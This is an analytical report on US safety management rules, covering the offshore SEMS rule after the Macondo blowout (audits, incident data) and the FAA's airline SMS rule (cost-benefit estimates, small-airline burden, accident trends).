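The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, raised a more basic objection to the rule in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). It argued that SEMS requires companies to carry out safety activities but not to reduce risk to any particular level. The Board preferred Britain's principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company has to keep reducing a risk until doing more would cost far more than the benefit justified.

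The investigators also found that before the blowout, BP and Transocean had stricter risk policies than the law then required. In a statement on the draft report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) said that many of these policies would have satisfied the new rule, but the companies had not followed them at Macondo. This is a strong argument against relying on written policies. SEMS also requires audits to check whether workers follow the policies, but the lack of rig audits makes this requirement a less convincing answer to that argument.

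Another objection was that the rule puts responsibility on the operator even when another company controls the work. Only 8 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon worked for BP, the operator, while 79 worked for Transocean. The Board wanted the American Petroleum Institute to extend SEMS responsibilities beyond the operator. It also wanted workers to elect safety representatives and BSEE to hire more specialists.

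The Board also criticised the data BSEE collected. Operators had to report losses of well control, but the Gulf of Mexico had no more than eight a year, too few to show a trend. Operators did not have to report all "kicks", unplanned flows of fluid into a well that can develop into a blowout. Transocean's records showed that its kicks in North America rose from 7 to 19 between 2006 and 2009. With that information, a regulator could have seen that risk was increasing before anyone lost control of a well.

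Industry groups had resisted wider reporting. When the regulator proposed collecting more data on gas releases in 2003, the Offshore Operators Committee said that reporting every release that shut down equipment would be burdensome and would not improve safety. The regulator answered that platforms have many ignition sources and that tracking releases could help prevent fires.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Blowout and Explosion* recommends that companies list their safety-critical equipment and state how each item must perform. Auditors and the regulator would have access to the list and could then compare a blowout preventer with a written standard, as well as check that the operator has a maintenance programme.

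The Board's investigators also wrote that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf. They based this on BSEE's audit findings, so it is not separate evidence. They were also writing before the third and fourth audit cycles.

### The industry's response

The industry has worked to improve audits through the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center accredits audit firms and wrote the checklist that many auditors use. In 2023 it revised its guidance on corrective action plans, which is meant to help operators address root causes. BSEE welcomed the revision but doubted that guidance alone would be enough. According to the Offshore Technology Conference, the Center's members also analysed the audit results in 2020 and 2023.

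This work can help auditors find more problems and help operators correct them better. It does not address the Chemical Safety Board's objection that the rule sets no goal for reducing risk.

### Who chooses the auditor?

An operator chooses an audit firm from those the Center has accredited, pays the firm and submits the firm's report to BSEE. A firm that is stricter than its competitors risks losing the client before the next audit. Accreditation can remove incompetent auditors, but it does not remove the incentive to be lenient, and the Center belongs to the industry being audited.

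The National Academies thought an internal audit could work better than an outside one if the auditors were truly independent of the managers running the facility, because insiders know where to look and the company is more likely to act on what they find. Small operators without enough staff would still need outside auditors. A representative of the Center told the committee that his company would continue its own audits even if outside audits became compulsory. The Marine Board had warned in 1990, as the National Academies recalled in 2012, that passing an outside inspection would give operators the same false reassurance as passing a government one.

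BSEE required outside audit leaders anyway, and the reports improved. This is evidence for accreditation, although BSEE was also asking for clearer reports at the time. Auditors find about eight deficiencies per report, so they are not approving everything they see.

Some audits also show signs of leniency. In the second cycle, BSEE challenged some auditors for classifying problems as "opportunities for improvement", which do not require a corrective action plan. Some of those findings became deficiencies as a result. In the fourth cycle, auditors praised leadership commitment or openness in very similar words 25 times, and some used nearly the same praise in many of their reports. BSEE can learn little about a company from such vague praise, although it does not prove that an auditor overlooked a hazard.

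BSEE could measure the effect by having its own auditors re-examine a random sample of facilities and comparing their results with the original audits. The National Academies recommended spot checks and some complete re-audits, though not specifically a random sample. BSEE already has the power to conduct such audits.

### The fifth cycle

In February 2026, the fourth-cycle analysis was still the newest listed in BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*. Audits are due every three years, so a fifth cycle would run until about the end of 2026. The industry has been preparing auditors for the fourth edition of API RP 75, which the rule has not yet adopted. Offshore Engineer (2025) describes a course based on that edition, with on-site practical training due to start in 2026.

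## Did the regulators show that the rules were worth their cost?

A regulator has to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost before it has any audits to learn from. The FAA concluded in 2015 that the benefits of the airline rule justified its costs, but its low estimate of the benefits was smaller than the cost. It also did not count what airlines would spend fixing the hazards they found.

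Congress had already ordered the rule, so the FAA's cost-benefit analysis could not change whether airlines would need an SMS. The FAA still had to do the analysis because, under presidential orders, federal agencies may issue a rule only if they determine that its benefits justify its costs.

### How an agency values a safety rule

An agency usually starts with past accidents and estimates what share of similar accidents the rule would prevent. It then puts a money value on the deaths, injuries and damage avoided, and compares the total with what companies will spend.

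The FAA values prevented deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $89 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $8.9 million to prevent one expected death. The FAA used this figure in the airline rule.

The FAA also discounts future costs and benefits at 7% a year, because money now is worth more than the same sum later. A benefit of $1 million in ten years therefore counts as about $508,000 today. Discounting tends to make safety rules look worse, since companies pay to set up a system before it can prevent accidents.

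The hardest step in comparing an SMS's benefits with its cost is estimating the share of accidents it would prevent. Engineers can test how often a cockpit warning device works, but an SMS prevents an accident only if the airline notices the right hazard, chooses a control that works and keeps using it. The Aircraft Electronics Association (AEA), a trade group, also said in *FAA ARC Publishes SMS Recommendations* that the FAA had not identified a "quantifiable problem" against which to measure SMS and its alternatives.

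### The estimates for airlines

The FAA estimated costs and benefits in its 2010 proposal and again in the final rule. All figures are in 2010 dollars.

| | 2010 proposal | 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2031 | 2014–2023 |
| Cost | $710.8 million | $224.3 million |
| Benefits | $1,143.1 million | $205.0–472.3 million |
| Cost, present value | $375.5 million | $135.1 million |
| Benefits, present value | $500.8 million | $104.9–241.9 million |
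| Benefits minus cost, present value | $125.3 million | –$30.2 million to $106.8 million |

The proposal covered twice as many years, so the totals are not directly comparable. The average annual cost fell from about $36 million to $22 million, and average annual benefits fell from about $57 million to between $20 million and $47 million. The proposal had forecast a clear net gain, but five years later the estimates ranged from a net loss to a net gain.

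The shorter period explains part of the change. The FAA assumed airlines would start paying in 2014 and benefits would start in 2017, so three of the ten years had costs but no benefits. The FAA estimated that paperwork and expanded reporting programmes would cost $59.5 million in those three years. If that sum is part of the $224.3 million total, the cost after 2016 averages at most $24 million a year, compared with at least $29 million a year in benefits. Over a longer period, even the low estimate of benefits might have exceeded the cost, as long as the fixes were cheap.

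In the final rule, the FAA added a reduction in employee compensation claims to the benefits it had listed in the proposal. Some claims could come from aircraft accidents, for example when turbulence injures a flight attendant. But the FAA had narrowed the definition of a hazard to exclude ordinary workplace injuries, so any savings on those injuries would come from airlines doing more than the rule required.

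The FAA's cost estimate included the labour of planning and documenting an SMS for all 90 airlines, although 72 of them had joined its pilot project by January 2012. If most of those 72 would have built an SMS without the rule, the rule cost less than the FAA estimated and also achieved less. Its main effect would then have been on the remaining airlines, and if those were mostly small, it would have protected fewer passengers for each dollar spent.

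### The missing cost of the fixes

The Aviation Suppliers Association, a trade group for parts distributors, objected in *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders* (2011) that the FAA had counted the benefits of the changes airlines would make under an SMS but not their cost. The group argued that an SMS prevents accidents only through the new procedures, training and equipment that follow from it, which airlines have to pay for. It wanted the FAA either to estimate those costs or to stop counting the benefits.

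The FAA did neither. In the final rule, it says that the costs of mitigation, its term for these fixes, are "not quantified". The association suspected that nobody could estimate them because nobody knew which hazards airlines would find. That is a fair reason for not estimating the total, but the FAA based its range of benefits on examples of possible fixes and could have estimated the cost of those same examples.

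Leaving out the cost of the fixes could change the result. At the low estimate, the rule's costs exceed its benefits even if every fix is free. At the high estimate, the rule at least breaks even if the fixes cost no more than $106.8 million in present value. Fixes range from adding a line to a checklist, which costs very little, to equipping old aircraft to record more flight data, which is expensive.

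The association thought fixes would become compulsory in practice, which would weaken the argument that they are not a cost of the rule because each airline decides which risks to accept. Once an airline writes a control into its manual, the FAA can penalise it for not following the manual. The association called such controls "pseudo-regulatory standards" that the FAA could enforce without the public consultation that a new regulation requires.

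The FAA answered that this was nothing new, because airlines already had to write and follow their own procedures for matters such as hazardous weather. If every airline needed the same control, the agency said, it would propose a separate rule and invite comments. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it confirms that an airline can be required to follow a fix once it is in the manual. The analysis should therefore count the cost of the fix as well as its benefit.

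### How 172 accidents became 123

The FAA began its estimate of benefits with accidents that US airlines had between late 2000 and 2010. It first counted 172 that an SMS might have prevented. After reading the comments on its proposal, it cut the number by 28%, to 123.

These are accidents whose causes airlines "could have" reduced with an SMS, which is a much weaker claim than saying an SMS would have prevented them. The published rule does not list the 49 accidents that the FAA removed, or give the likelihood that an SMS would have prevented each of the others. For details, it refers readers to a longer evaluation in the docket, the public file on the rule.

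The Aviation Suppliers Association had reviewed the original list and found several accidents that it thought no SMS could have prevented. In December 2003, a gust of wind knocked the driver out of a belt loader, which then rolled into a parked Comair jet without hurting anyone on board. In May 2001, turbulence injured a flight attendant on a US Airways flight, and forecasters had issued no warning of turbulence in the area.

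The belt loader is a good example of an accident that has little to do with passenger safety. The turbulence case is less convincing. An airline cannot prevent turbulence, but it can look at where and when its flight attendants get hurt and keep them seated longer during the climb, without needing a forecast for any particular flight.

The association also pointed out that the accidents on the FAA's list had killed 426 people, more than half of them in the November 2001 crash of American Airlines flight 587. The plane lost its tail fin after a pilot made excessive rudder movements in another aircraft's wake. The group wrote that an SMS would have needed "a level of prediction bordering on the supernatural" to foresee the accident. But the NTSB named part of American's pilot training as a contributing factor. An airline can review its own training, though its reviewers might not have known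 that the rudder movements could break the fin.

The group was probably also wrong to say that the FAA had assumed an SMS would prevent all 172 accidents. If an SMS prevented every such accident, and deaths would otherwise have continued at the same rate, the rule would have saved about 724 lives between 2015 and 2031. The FAA put the benefits at $1,143.1 million in its 2010 proposal. That is less than $1.6 million a life, even if none of that sum was for injuries or wrecked aircraft, and far below the $8.9 million a life the FAA used later. The agency must therefore have assumed that an SMS would prevent only a fraction of the harm. It wrote in the proposal that the rate of prevention would depend on how severe each problem was and what airlines could do about it.

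A stronger objection was that accidents had already been falling during the decade the FAA studied, even as airlines flew more miles. If accidents continued to fall for other reasons, an SMS would have fewer left to prevent. The FAA acknowledged in the final rule that the accident rate had "decreased substantially" over ten years.

The proposal offered little direct evidence that an SMS works. In 2009 the FAA had asked companies about their experience. Seven airlines replied, all of which had an SMS or parts of one, and six reported good results. One said it had reduced risk and operating costs. These airlines were volunteers judging their own systems, so their answers are weak evidence of how well a compulsory SMS would work at an airline that did not want one.

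### How many deaths would the rule have to prevent?

A break-even calculation shows how effective an SMS would need to be to justify its cost, without estimating how effective it is. If each prevented death is valued at $8.9 million, SMSs would need to prevent about 25 deaths in ten years to cover the FAA's cost figure of $224.3 million. With discounting, the number rises to about 30 because most of the benefits come later than the costs.

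| Cost used | Total over ten years | Deaths the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| FAA estimate | $224 million | 25 |
| FAA estimate, plus the same again for fixes | $449 million | 50 |
| Aviation Suppliers Association's staff costs, applied to all 90 airlines | $1,007 million | 113 |

The second row is only an illustration, since nobody knows what the fixes cost. The third row is almost certainly too high, because few of the smaller airlines would hire 12 clerks to collect data. The association thought a typical company would need that many among 20 full-time employees for its SMS, at a total of $1.1 million a year.

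The calculation leaves out the cost of injuries and aircraft losses, and including it would lower the break-even number. It also assumes that the FAA's cost estimate is right and that the deaths prevented would have happened without the rule. Airlines' voluntary SMSs or the rule on stall training might have prevented some of them anyway.

The Colgan crash killed 50 people, a loss of $445 million by the FAA's measure, which is about twice the estimated cost of the rule. The rule would therefore break even if it had about a 50% chance of preventing one such crash in ten years. The FAA's high estimate of the benefits, $472.3 million, equals the value of about 53 lives, slightly more than the number lost in the Colgan crash.

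Preventing 25 deaths would mean preventing only about 6% of the 426 deaths in the accidents the FAA first counted, but about 12% or more if flight 587 is excluded. The rule also could not prevent 25 deaths in a decade when fewer than 25 people would have died without it. This is a real possibility, because US airlines had very few passenger deaths in the years after the Colgan crash.

The FAA's ten-year forecast ended in 2023, but accident counts alone are not enough to tell whether it was right. The published summary gives the predicted savings in dollars but not the predicted number of accidents with and without an SMS. To check the forecast, someone would have to estimate how many accidents airlines would have had without the rule and find out what airlines spent, including on fixes.

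### The burden on small airlines

The FAA reversed its view of the rule's impact on small airlines between the proposal and the final rule. In 2010 it estimated that an airline with up to nine aircraft would pay $253,500 a year for the first three years and about $233,000 a year after that. It considered the impact significant because the cost could exceed 3% of a small airline's operating costs. By 2015 it had cut the estimate for the first three years to $164,500 a year and concluded that the impact was not significant.

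| Small companies, by fleet | Number | Yearly cost, first three years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 aircraft | 29 | $164,500 |
| 10 to 47 aircraft | 26 | $206,400 |
| More than 47 aircraft | 5 | $408,000 |

On these averages, the smallest airlines still pay the most for their size, at least $18,000 per aircraft compared with at most $8,500 in the third group. Small airlines would also spend 3,045 hours a year on planning and documents, compared with 2,732 for medium-sized ones. The FAA expected medium and large airlines to save money by using quality management systems they already had.

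The FAA based its new conclusion on revenue. It had figures for 54 of the 60 small companies, and the rule would cost each of those 54 less than 2% of its 2011 operating revenue. But many airlines keep only a small part of their revenue as profit. A company with a 4% profit margin would lose almost half its profit if the rule cost it nearly 2% of revenue.

The AEA told the FAA that small airlines had too few incidents for an SMS to be worth the cost, and that the agency had failed to analyse alternatives. The first point is partly right. An airline with five aircraft may go years without a pattern in its own data, so its SMS has to rely more on judgement and on hazards that other airlines have found. But the rule also requires an airline to assess the risks before it introduces a new type of aircraft, an assessment it can do without having had many incidents.

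The FAA replied that Congress had ordered the rule and that the agency had considered two alternatives. One would have given airlines more time to write their implementation plans, and the other more time to carry them out. The agency decided that the safety benefits lost through delay would outweigh the savings. Neither alternative would have reduced what a small airline eventually had to do.

The FAA also pointed to its free software, which about 64 airlines were using, at a cost to taxpayers of up to $2.6 million a year. It said small airlines already working on an SMS had reported benefits similar to those at larger airlines, but it gave no figures.

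The two sides disagreed most about paperwork. The Aviation Suppliers Association estimated that one airline would spend about 50,600 hours on it in the first year and 48,500 hours in each later year. The FAA estimated about 300,700 hours a year for all 90 airlines during the first three years, or roughly 3,300 per airline, plus the time to expand employee reporting. After that, it expected a small airline to need only a part-time employee to keep the records.

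The FAA's figures are more believable for small airlines. The agency drew on the pilot project and industry comments, and it took its estimate for updating manuals from the airlines' trade association. The parts distributors assumed that the rule set no limit on the data an airline had to collect. The final rule reduced that worry by requiring each SMS to suit the airline's size and complexity. When the FAA extended the rule in 2024, it proposed deleting the sentence that sets this requirement but kept it.

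The association also worried that the SMS would take managers away from other work. It expected the accountable executive to spend 416 hours a year on the SMS, a fifth of a full-time job, and feared "paralysis by analysis", in which staff assessed risks when they could have been reducing them. This burden is hard to quantify, but it is real, because a small airline's director of safety may have nobody to share the work with.

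### Why the offshore calculation depends on blowouts

A cost-benefit analysis has to use the costs and benefits of the same safety management system. The offshore regulator's 2009 cost estimate assumed that many small operators would buy a ready-made template and not adapt it, which lowers the estimated cost of the rule. But an operator with an unadapted template is also unlikely to find the hazards of its own platforms, so that spending would not produce the benefits of a well-designed SEMS.

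The regulator's accident data are not enough to estimate the benefit of the SEMS rule. Linking an accident to hazards analysis shows only that better analysis might have helped. To estimate the benefit, the regulator would also need to know how often operators with a SEMS do the analysis well.

Blowouts make the calculation even harder. At the FAA's value of a life, the 11 deaths on the Deepwater Horizon were a loss of about $98 million. The spill of millions of barrels of oil did far more damage, so the value of the offshore rule depends mainly on how much it reduces the chance of another spill like that.

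Suppose that a rule costs the industry $50 million a year and a major blowout causes $50 billion in damage (both figures are invented). The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a blowout by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.9%. A regulator could reasonably believe that a SEMS would achieve this, but would have to wait many centuries for enough blowouts to tell the two rates apart.

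## Has offshore work become safer since the rule?

The number of injuries per hour worked that keep offshore workers from their normal duties is about half what it was in 2010. Losses of well control, which can become blowouts, show no lasting trend. Reported fires and gas releases have risen, at least partly because the regulator clarified what operators must report. These figures cannot separate the effect of SEMS from the effects of other changes in the same years.

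### The longest series

Before 2010, operators could choose whether to tell the regulator how many hours their people worked. The SEMS rule (30 CFR 250.1929) requires every active operator to report its hours, injuries and small oil spills on a yearly form. The companies that filed for 2010 produced only about 84% of offshore oil and gas, so the data for the first compulsory year are incomplete. By 2024, the companies that filed produced over 99%.

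BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* go back further, with accident counts from 2007 to 2025. Its *Performance Data Table 2024* (2025) adds measures of activity from 2010.

| | 2007–09, yearly average | 2012–14, yearly average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Injuries | 315 | 291 | 192 |
| Fires | 137 | 124 | 182 |
| Explosions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gas releases | 25 | 17 | 121 |
| Losses of well control | 4 | 6 | 0 |
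| Spills of a barrel or more | 65 | 26 | 9 |
| Hours worked | No reliable figure | 121 million | 69 million |
| Wells started | No comparable figure | 348 | 123 (in 2024) |
| Platforms | 3,557 (Gulf only, January 2010) | 2,677 | 1,413 (in 2024) |

Activity has shrunk so much that the counts alone are misleading, so the next table divides them by hours worked, installations or oil produced. BSEE published some of these rates, and the rest are calculated from its figures. DART injuries are injuries and illnesses that lead to days away from work, restricted duty or a job transfer.

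| Rate | 2010 | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | What the figures permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 50 million hours | 6.4 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0 | No trend |
| DART injuries per 200,000 hours | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | An association with the rule |
| Losses of well control per million drilling hours | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | No trend |
| Fires per 100 platforms and rigs | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 10.9 | – | Nothing, because reporting changed |
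| Gas releases per million production hours | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | Nothing, because reporting changed |
| Spills of a barrel or more per 100 million barrels of oil produced | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | An association, but not on every measure |

Two official tables that BSEE issued in September 2025 disagree on whether one or three of the deaths in 2024 fell under its jurisdiction. BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) corrects errors in the hours and injuries for the previous five years. It also drops fires, losses of well control and platform numbers, because BSEE says mixing them with operators' own reports had confused readers. BSEE still publishes those data elsewhere, but readers may have to calculate the rates themselves.

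### Injuries and deaths

BSEE reports on its website that injury and incident rates have generally fallen since 2010, but it wrote in its 2024 review of audits that the activity-adjusted measures for 2010–2022 levelled off and occasionally got worse. Both descriptions fit the DART rate, which fell by 40% between 2010 and 2015 and then stayed at about 0.3 until COVID-19 cases distorted it. The 2025 figure is a clear improvement, but it covers only one year.

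The early fall coincided with the first SEMS deadline, in November 2011, and with the first audits. The rate for drilling work alone also fell, from 0.60 in 2010 to 0.31 in 2025, so less drilling does not fully explain the early fall. The rate for all recordable injuries fell faster, but that series is less reliable because, until BSEE clarified the form in 2018–19, some operators entered their total injuries on a line meant only for the milder ones, which counted the serious ones twice.

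Since 2013, the DART rate has fallen only for contractors, from 0.33 to 0.18. The rate for operators' own employees went from 0.34 to 0.38, but it fluctuates a lot because it is based on only about 20 to 30 injuries a year. Contractors may really have become safer, and SEMS requires operators to check how they work. But it also requires operators to evaluate a contractor's safety record before hiring it, which gives contractors a reason to record fewer injuries.

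Deaths are too few to show a trend. One worker died each year from 2014 to 2018, and 20 died from 2019 to 2022. BSEE had jurisdiction over only 8 of those 20 deaths, and the others included deaths from helicopter accidents, lifeboat accidents and COVID-19. BSEE said of the 2022 data that the death rate for all offshore activities had "remained high since 2019" (quoted in the specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy). The presidential commission on the spill found that from 2004 to 2009, before the rule, the death rate per hour worked in US waters was more than four times the European rate (cited in Weaver, 2014, *The Role of the Regulator*).

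### Losses of well control

A loss of well control can range from a leak the crew soon stops to a fire that destroys a rig. In July 2013, twenty months after the SEMS deadline, Walter Oil & Gas lost control of a well at South Timbalier Block 220 in the Gulf. According to BSEE, all 44 people on the drilling rig got off safely, and the Coast Guard confirmed that the leaking gas caught fire that night. The flow subsided within two days because the well plugged itself.

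Operators report so few losses of well control each year that grouping the years helps. They reported 22 from 2010 to 2014, or 0.09 per million drilling hours; 7 from 2015 to 2019, or 0.04 per million; and 15 from 2020 to 2025, or 0.12 per million. The difference between the first and last periods could easily be due to chance.

In 2021 the rate reached its highest level since 2010. It stayed near that level for two more years, then was zero in 2024 and 2025. At the average rate for 2010–2023, operators would have had about four events in those two years, and the chance of none would have been about 2%. That is encouraging, although the best two years out of sixteen will always look unusual. It is also hard to credit a sudden improvement in 2024 to a rule that operators had been following since 2011.

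The confidential SafeOCS scheme received 995 reports of failed blowout preventers and related equipment in 2019 and 389 in 2021, a fall from 39 to 22 per million drilling hours. Losses of well control rose from two to four over the same period. Most of the equipment failures are minor, and crews find more than 85% of all failures while the equipment is not operating, usually during maintenance or testing. Fewer reports can mean better equipment, less testing or less reporting. For a separate group of safety valves on producing wells, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated that operators did not report about 35% of failures in 2019 and 41% in 2020.

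### Fires, gas releases and spills

In 2019 BSEE told operators that soot, charring, melting or a smell can be evidence of a fire they have to report. According to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025), this probably contributed to the rise in the fire rate. The agency's severity ratings support that explanation. In 2024, 64% of reported fires had no visible flame. Fires in the most severe category, which covers large fires and those that could have got out of control, fell from about 11 (9% of fires) in 2022 to 3 (2%) in 2024.

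The same notice clarified which other incidents operators must report, and reported gas releases jumped from 20 in 2019 to 73 in 2020. The notice explains the later changes less fully, because reported releases fell to 44 in 2021 and then rose to 121 by 2024. Operators may have been slow to adopt the new guidance, or more gas may have been escaping. It is impossible to tell which from the totals alone, because gas releases are not rated by severity as fires are. This gap is serious because escaping gas can cause an explosion.

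Since 2013, spills of a barrel or more have fallen by about 60% relative to oil production but have hardly changed relative to the number of platforms. Both measures are reasonable, because a spill can come from a busy well or from an old pipe on a platform that produces very little.

Data on oil spills cover a longer period. In 2004–2009, between 0.8 and 27 barrels were spilled per million produced each year, according to BOEMRE's *Incident Rates for 2004*, a table that runs to 2010. The two worst years, 2005 and 2008, both had severe hurricanes in the Gulf. From 2011 to 2024, the rate was usually below 2, although a single undersea leak of about 16,000 barrels raised it to 26 in 2017. But excluding the Deepwater Horizon spill, the rate was already down to 0.6 in 2010, before any operator had to have a SEMS.

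### The Center for Offshore Safety's figures

Members of the Center for Offshore Safety, the industry group that accredits SEMS auditors, reported 4 events in the group's most serious category in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. This category includes deaths, losses of well control, large releases of hazardous material and accidents that cost at least $1 million. The rate per 200,000 hours rose from 0.02 in 2019 to 0.08 in 2020, then fell to 0.04 in 2021.

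Companies choose whether to join the Center, and its members worked about two-thirds of all offshore hours in 2020. If safer companies are more likely to join, the figures will make the industry look safer than it is. The category also combines accidents to individual workers with failures that could destroy a platform, so we can learn little about either from a change in the total.

The Center's maintenance figures are more informative. In 2021 its operators completed an average of 89% of their planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing on time, and the worst operator completed 72%. These companies volunteered for scrutiny and still fell behind, which makes it less surprising that SEMS auditors keep finding problems with equipment upkeep.

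### The National Academies' 2023 study

The most thorough independent assessment is the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), which examined the risk of a catastrophic failure in the Gulf. The committee lacked the trend data to calculate how that risk had changed since the 2010 blowout, so it relied on briefings, published research and its members' own judgement and experience. It divided the management of catastrophic risk into 15 elements, such as hardware, staffing and regulation, and rated the maturity of each on a five-level scale, both at the time of the blowout and at the time of the study.

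The committee concluded that most of the industry was approaching the middle of the scale on most elements and had improved considerably since 2010. It credited SEMS, along with stricter rules on well control and production equipment, better data sharing, better training and BSEE's risk-based inspections. In another chapter, it called compulsory SEMS "potentially the most significant safety reform" after the blowout.

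These ratings are the opinions of people who know the industry, so they deserve some weight. But the scale measures how well companies manage hazards, not how often accidents happen. Adopting a SEMS is likely to raise a company's rating by itself, so the ratings cannot show that SEMS reduces accidents.

The committee still found important gaps. SEMS has no specific standards for the training and competence of people in safety-critical jobs, and the industry had made no visible collective commitment to a culture that supports safety. Companies were also reluctant to share data because they feared legal liability.

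The National Academies' chapter *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) calls the trends in process safety incidents "inconclusive". It finds that the indicators have improved since 2010 but are still not good enough to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

The chapter also warns against using injury rates for that purpose. Several offshore disasters occurred in the 1980s, then none on that scale for about 20 years, until 2009 and 2010. The injury rate does not predict this pattern. BSEE's figures show injury risk and major-accident risk moving in opposite directions between 2010 and 2013, when the DART rate fell by about a quarter while the rate of losses of well control doubled.

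### Why the figures cannot isolate SEMS

SEMS was one of several changes made after the blowout, so if blowouts become rarer, the totals alone will not show which rules were responsible. The government also tightened its drilling rules, created a new regulator and increased the average number of inspectors from 77 in 2010 to 135 in 2013. The industry spent billions of dollars on equipment to cap a blown-out well, and in 2016 BSEE issued another rule on well control. McAndrews, who reviewed the regulatory changes soon after the spill, expected the detailed technical rules and the broader management rules together to make deepwater blowouts less likely.

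The industry also changed. Companies removed more than half of the shallow-water platforms in the Gulf between 2010 and 2022, while the number in deeper water stayed at 73. Deepwater platforms were on average 17 years younger than the others in 2022, and large companies with established safety programmes run most of them. The accident rate for the whole industry could therefore fall without any company becoming safer. However, the average age of platforms rose from 24 years in 2010 to 37 in 2022, which tends to raise the rate.

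Oil prices collapsed in the second half of 2014, and hours worked fell from 127 million that year to 68 million in 2017. Companies that cut staff may keep their most experienced workers, which would lower the injury rate. They may also leave too few people to maintain the equipment, which would raise other risks.

Comparing offshore operators with oil companies on land, where the SEMS rule does not apply, could remove some of these influences. BSEE reports that offshore injury rates were lower than those of the US oil and gas industry as a whole until 2020, when operators began including COVID-19 cases. This gap would suggest an effect of SEMS only if it had widened after 2011.

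Blowouts like the one that prompted the rule in 2010 are too rare to show whether it has made offshore work safer. The Gulf has had no similar blowout since, but it had also gone decades without one before then, with no such rule in place.

### The missing regression study

No published study appears to have used regression to isolate the effect of the SEMS rule from changes in activity, water depth and the age of platforms. Researchers have fitted trends to BSEE's data and found that the industry has become safer, but they could not tell whether the regulator's approach was responsible. In the nearest equivalent, Acheampong used regression to examine safety regulation and accidents in UK waters from 1995 to 2011, after noting that the evidence for Britain's risk-based rules was largely anecdotal.

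Comparing operators that already had a SEMS with those that did not would test the US rule better than a simple before-and-after study. Roughly half of operators had one in 2009, so if the rule worked, accident rates should have fallen faster at the companies that had to create one. Many of those companies were small and have since left the industry, which would complicate the analysis. BSEE keeps safety profiles of operators and facilities but does not publish them, and outside researchers cannot always link the data it does release.

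## Did safety management systems cause the very low US airline death rate?

US airlines had become much safer before Part 5 required them to have an SMS, so the rule cannot have caused most of the improvement. Airlines' voluntary safety programmes may have helped, but so may cockpit warning devices, newer aircraft and better pilot training. Fatal accidents are now too rare to use accident counts to work out how much each of these contributed.

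### Fatal accidents since 1990

| Period | Fatal accidents | Accidents that killed passengers | Passengers killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 34 | 15 | 784 |
| 2000–08 | 17 | 6 | 429 |
| 2009–17 | 5 | 1 | 45 |

The first column covers passenger and cargo flights by Part 121 carriers and comes mostly from the NTSB's *Table 5. Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008*. The last figure in that column is a later NTSB total for 2001–17, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, minus the figures for the earlier years. The passenger columns come from the NTSB's *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities*. The table leaves out the four aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001. The NTSB includes such intentional acts in its accident counts but not in its accident rates, according to its *Statistical Reviews* (2026).

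The number of flights rose over the same period, so the risk per flight fell faster than the counts did. Airlines had 3.8 fatal accidents per 10 million departures in the 1990s and 1.7 in 2000–08. Small commuter airlines came under Part 121 only in 1997, so the table also leaves out their earlier crashes.

Colgan 3407 was the only accident that killed passengers in 2009–17. The next passenger death was on the Southwest flight whose engine failed in April 2018, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*, which reproduces NTSB figures for scheduled flights, shows only two deaths on board from 2010 to 2021, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

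Cargo flights have a worse recent record than those figures suggest. The trade association's table shows no deaths in 2013, but a UPS cargo plane crashed that August while approaching Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots (Claims Journal, 2014). Subtracting the accidents that killed passengers from the total does not give the number of cargo crashes, because some accidents on passenger flights kill only crew members or people on the ground.

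### The two accidents of 2025

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet flying for American near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). In November the left engine of a UPS cargo plane separated from the wing during takeoff at Louisville, Kentucky. AIN (2026) reported that the crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

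Both airlines had to have an SMS. But the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* says the design of the airspace around the Washington airport posed an "intolerable risk". An airline can assess the danger of an approach and refuse to fly it, but it cannot redesign the airspace. The FAA is responsible for that, and Part 5 applies to neither the FAA nor the Army. The collision is therefore stronger evidence about how the government managed that airspace than about the airline rule.

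The Louisville crash could be more relevant to Part 5, because an airline's SMS has to cover maintenance. If UPS could have found a weakness in the engine's attachment by inspecting it or by studying earlier faults, the crash would be evidence against its SMS. That evidence would be much weaker if nobody could reasonably have found the problem.

### Where the 83% figure comes from

The FAA often cites an 83% fall in the "fatality risk" of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) together with "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". It does not credit airlines' own SMSs, although it says voluntary reporting gave CAST important data.

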